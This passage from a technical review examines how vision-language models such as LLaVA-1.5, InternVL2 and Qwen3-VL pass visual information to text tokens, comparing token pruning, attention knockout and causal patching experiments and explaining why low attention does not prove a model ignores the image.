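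The other captioning dataset, Flickr30k, doesn't fit this inference either. The two settings are only 2.2 points apart there when 75% of the tokens are deleted, and at 90%, random deletion before the language model scores almost ten points higher than the other setting. On Nocaps, the score falls from 100.9 with half the tokens deleted to 27.2 with three-quarters deleted. Since the score measures similarity to captions written by people, a sudden drop on Nocaps but not on Flickr30k may have more to do with how the model worded its captions than with what it could recognise.

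A fairer comparison uses random deletion at both depths, which Chen and colleagues' results allow when half the image tokens are deleted. Relative to the full model, random deletion before the first layer (K=0) lowered scores by 1.4 points on A-OKVQA and 2.4 on Flickr30k. In their retrained model, random deletion after two layers (K=2) lowered them by 0.3 and 1.9. Processing the whole image for two layers therefore improved scores by about a point or less on these tests, and it gave no advantage on Nocaps. This agrees with Endo and colleagues' result.

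Reading, which OCR-VQA tests, may be different. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 0.55 on it with all its visual tokens, 0.49 with a random half deleted at K=0, and 0.55 with half deleted by rank at K=2. The ranking could also explain the gap between the two pruned scores, if it tends to keep patches that contain text.

### Blocking attention instead of deleting tokens

Attention knockout tests transfer more directly. It leaves every token in place and blocks chosen links between them. Before the softmax, the program adds a matrix M to the attention scores:

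$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right), \qquad M_{ts} = -\infty \;\text{ if token } t \text{ may not attend to token } s$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. For example, if a question token gives 50% of its attention to other question tokens, 30% to the image and 20% to the system prompt, blocking the image raises the share for other question tokens to 71% and the share for the system prompt to 29%. The visual tokens can still attend to one another and continue to change from layer to layer.

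Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this to LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used about 5,500 GQA questions of six kinds and blocked links in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image in the earliest layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 caused a second drop, of about 21% for four of the six kinds. Patches without the objects in the question accounted for most of the first drop, while patches with those objects accounted for most of the second. They infer that the question's tokens first take in a general impression of the scene and then the relevant details.

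In the middle layers, blocking the last token of the prompt from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to 30%, while blocking it from attending to the image made almost no difference. In this account, visual information reaches the answer through the question.

The large early drop may still be compatible with Endo and colleagues' finding that early access to the deleted tokens gave no benefit, because the knockout blocks every visual token, while FastV leaves a quarter of them, which may be enough for a general impression. "Early" is also approximate, since a knockout window centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8. Zhang and colleagues found less of this first transfer in the 7-billion-parameter version. Part of the drop may simply reflect disrupted attention, since the model was never trained with these links missing.

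In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers by asking InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. A language model then compared the objects in each new description with those in the original description. The F1 score combines the share of the original objects that the new description mentions with the share of objects in the new description that were in the original. Because the language model judges inconsistently, even an almost unaffected description scores only about 0.8.

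| Links to the image that they blocked | F1 |
|---|---|
| From the generated words, in all layers | 0.4 |
| From the request "describe the image", in all layers | 0 |
| Outside layers 20–40 only, for the different sets of tokens | 0.75–0.81 |

With the first block in place, the model could still name the main objects, so the tokens of a generic request must have held a summary of the image. It left out details such as a bagel and a smartphone, and described a man's white cap as black. Access to the image in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the network, was enough for a nearly complete description.

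The zero in the second row is harder to interpret. The model replied that it could not describe images, even though its generated words had full access to the picture. It may have refused because the request's tokens carried no sign of an image. In that case, the zero does not measure how much information the model could have drawn directly from the picture while generating words.

Kaduri and colleagues then had InternVL2-76B answer yes-or-no questions from MME using only what remained from the earlier request. It averaged 61% with the request's tokens alone, 62% with only the 2% of visual tokens that had received the most attention, and 77% with both, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. The request's tokens held a summary of the image made before the question was known, which was fairly good for recognising scenes (73.5%) and famous people (70%) but no better than guessing for counting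 and colours.

Other experiments trace the transfer to particular words. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies several text tokens that receive image information, which explains why blocking only the last one doesn't stop the transfer. *From Vision to Language* (2026) finds that visual information passes mainly through words for visible things, although blocking affected LLaVA-OneVision less than other models.

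### The route a model uses and the route it can use

Knockout has a weakness in common with deletion. If the score stays the same, the model may not have been using the blocked path, or it may have switched to another. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, separated these cases with causal patching. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different answers, then copied the vectors of some tokens from the second run into the first. If x is the first input, x̃ the second, and ỹ the second input's answer, the effect of the copy is

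$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{copy}}(\tilde y) - p_x(\tilde y)}{p_{\tilde x}(\tilde y) - p_x(\tilde y)}$$

where $p_x$ and $p_{\tilde x}$ are the model's output probabilities in ordinary runs on the two inputs, and $p_{\text{copy}}$ those after the copy. A score of 0 means that the copied vectors changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that the model answered as if it had received the second image. Both images are intact and no link is blocked, so the model has less reason to change its route.

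To compare the two routes directly, they copied the question's vectors in every layer, so that the text tokens described one image and the visual tokens another. The first column below shows how often the answer followed the text tokens. The next two show the change in accuracy, in points, under knockout. For the last, they replaced the image with random noise and supplied the question's vectors from a run with the original. All results are for natural photographs:

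| Task | Answer follows the text tokens | Last token blocked from the image | Question blocked from the image | Accuracy with a noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
| Location of one object | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

For spatial relations, the two methods agree that the answer depends on information in the question's tokens. For naming, they disagree. Patching indicates that the last token reads the object directly from the visual tokens in the later layers. Yet blocking that direct path did no harm, because the text tokens also held enough information to name the object. With only the knockout result, a researcher would conclude that the model does not read objects directly from the image. (The naming figure in the first column comes from only 61 pairs of photographs, but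 all 200 pairs of simple coloured shapes gave the same result.)

The same fallback could make late pruning look harmless. A model that normally reads visual tokens at layer 25 might perform just as well when they are removed at layer 20, because its text tokens contain a usable copy of the information. Pruning would then show that the model doesn't need the later reading, but it wouldn't show that the model normally skips it.

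The route also depends on the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, naming relied more on the text tokens. This may help explain why earlier knockout studies disagree. Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct reading, but half of their question types offer two options, such as "wood or metal". Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 open questions about objects and concluded that the last token extracts the answer from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers.

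Knockout can also miss processing among the visual tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compares blocking text from the image with making the visual tokens skip layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking had no effect in layers 6 to 12, but skipping those layers did great damage. The model was still processing the image in those layers, though no useful information was passing to the text. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives an example of what such processing can produce. The tokens for a plate are uninformative in the early layers, and the words "plate", "white" and "round" can be decoded only from the middle layers on.

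### Why low attention does not prove disuse

Attention is a poor measure of how much a model uses an image. FastV found that the image receives only a few per cent of the attention in deep layers, and this is often the first evidence cited that a model has stopped using it.

A token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, and attention sinks have value vectors close to zero. A sink with a weight of 0.90 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.20.

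Averaging across heads can also hide a head that attends strongly to the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each layer. If one of them gives 64% of its attention to the image and the others give none, the layer's average is 2%.

Attention measurements also depend on which tokens are attending, and Chen and colleagues measured only attention from the words of the answer. In InternVL2-76B, over 60% of that attention goes to the request, which makes up less than 5% of the sequence. Kaduri and colleagues show that the request's tokens contain a summary of the image, so some of the attention counted as going to text retrieves visual information.

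Attention scores give some information about which visual tokens the model uses. In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* finds that hiding low-attention visual tokens from the text has little effect, while hiding high-attention ones lowers performance considerably. However, the content of the hidden tokens could reach the text through other visual tokens.

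### Deleting every visual token at one layer

Deleting all the visual tokens at some layer rules out the second explanation, because none are left to carry the information. If the model keeps its score after the deletion but fails without an image, the text tokens must have taken in what the task required by that layer. Wu and colleagues place the information horizon at about layer 16 for general questions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is good evidence that answering those questions doesn't require reading directly from visual tokens in later layers.

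Later layers may still reason about the image even when they no longer need the visual tokens. For example, to answer whether a cup is to the left of a plate, the text tokens might hold both positions by layer 16 and the model might compare them at layer 20. Salazar and colleagues' results on spatial relations fit this. After the intermediate layers had transferred the visual information to the text tokens, replacing the visual tokens no longer changed the answer, but replacing the question's vectors still did. The question's words were the same in both runs, so only the image could have made those vectors differ.

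Zhang and colleagues also found that in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the correct answer at the last position stayed near zero until around the middle of the model, just after the visual information had reached the question. It then rose to between 20% and 70%, depending on the kind of question. The model therefore did at least part of the processing needed to answer after this transfer.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, information found only in the visual stream declines with depth, while information found only in the language stream rises sharply near the end. The paper interprets this as visual information being converted into language information. If a measurement classifies information by the tokens that hold it, a late layer could therefore appear to use only language while processing information that came from the image.

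Whether visual tokens are unnecessary also depends on the form of the answer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) let Qwen2.5-VL-32B attend to the image while it processed a question, then blocked access while it wrote the answer. On two counting tasks, direct answers stayed as accurate as before, but answers with step-by-step reasoning became less accurate. On one of the tasks, the loss was small if the block began after the model had written 64 tokens of its answer. When the researchers replaced the stored image vectors with those of an altered image, the answers shifted towards the new count, but only if the replacement came before the model had written down the colours it needed.

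How much the model still needs access to the image depends on more than the words already written. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer in two conditions, then blocked the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80% to 66% when they had not. The text was identical, so the difference must come from the internal vectors the model had computed.

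A follow-up question can make the visual tokens necessary again. In one example, the model correctly says that the only yellow star is in the lower left of the picture. It is then asked how many green objects are in that quarter, which it cannot work out from its first answer. In tests of this kind, blocking the image lowered accuracy when the earlier answer gave only the location, but had almost no effect when it also listed the objects' colours.
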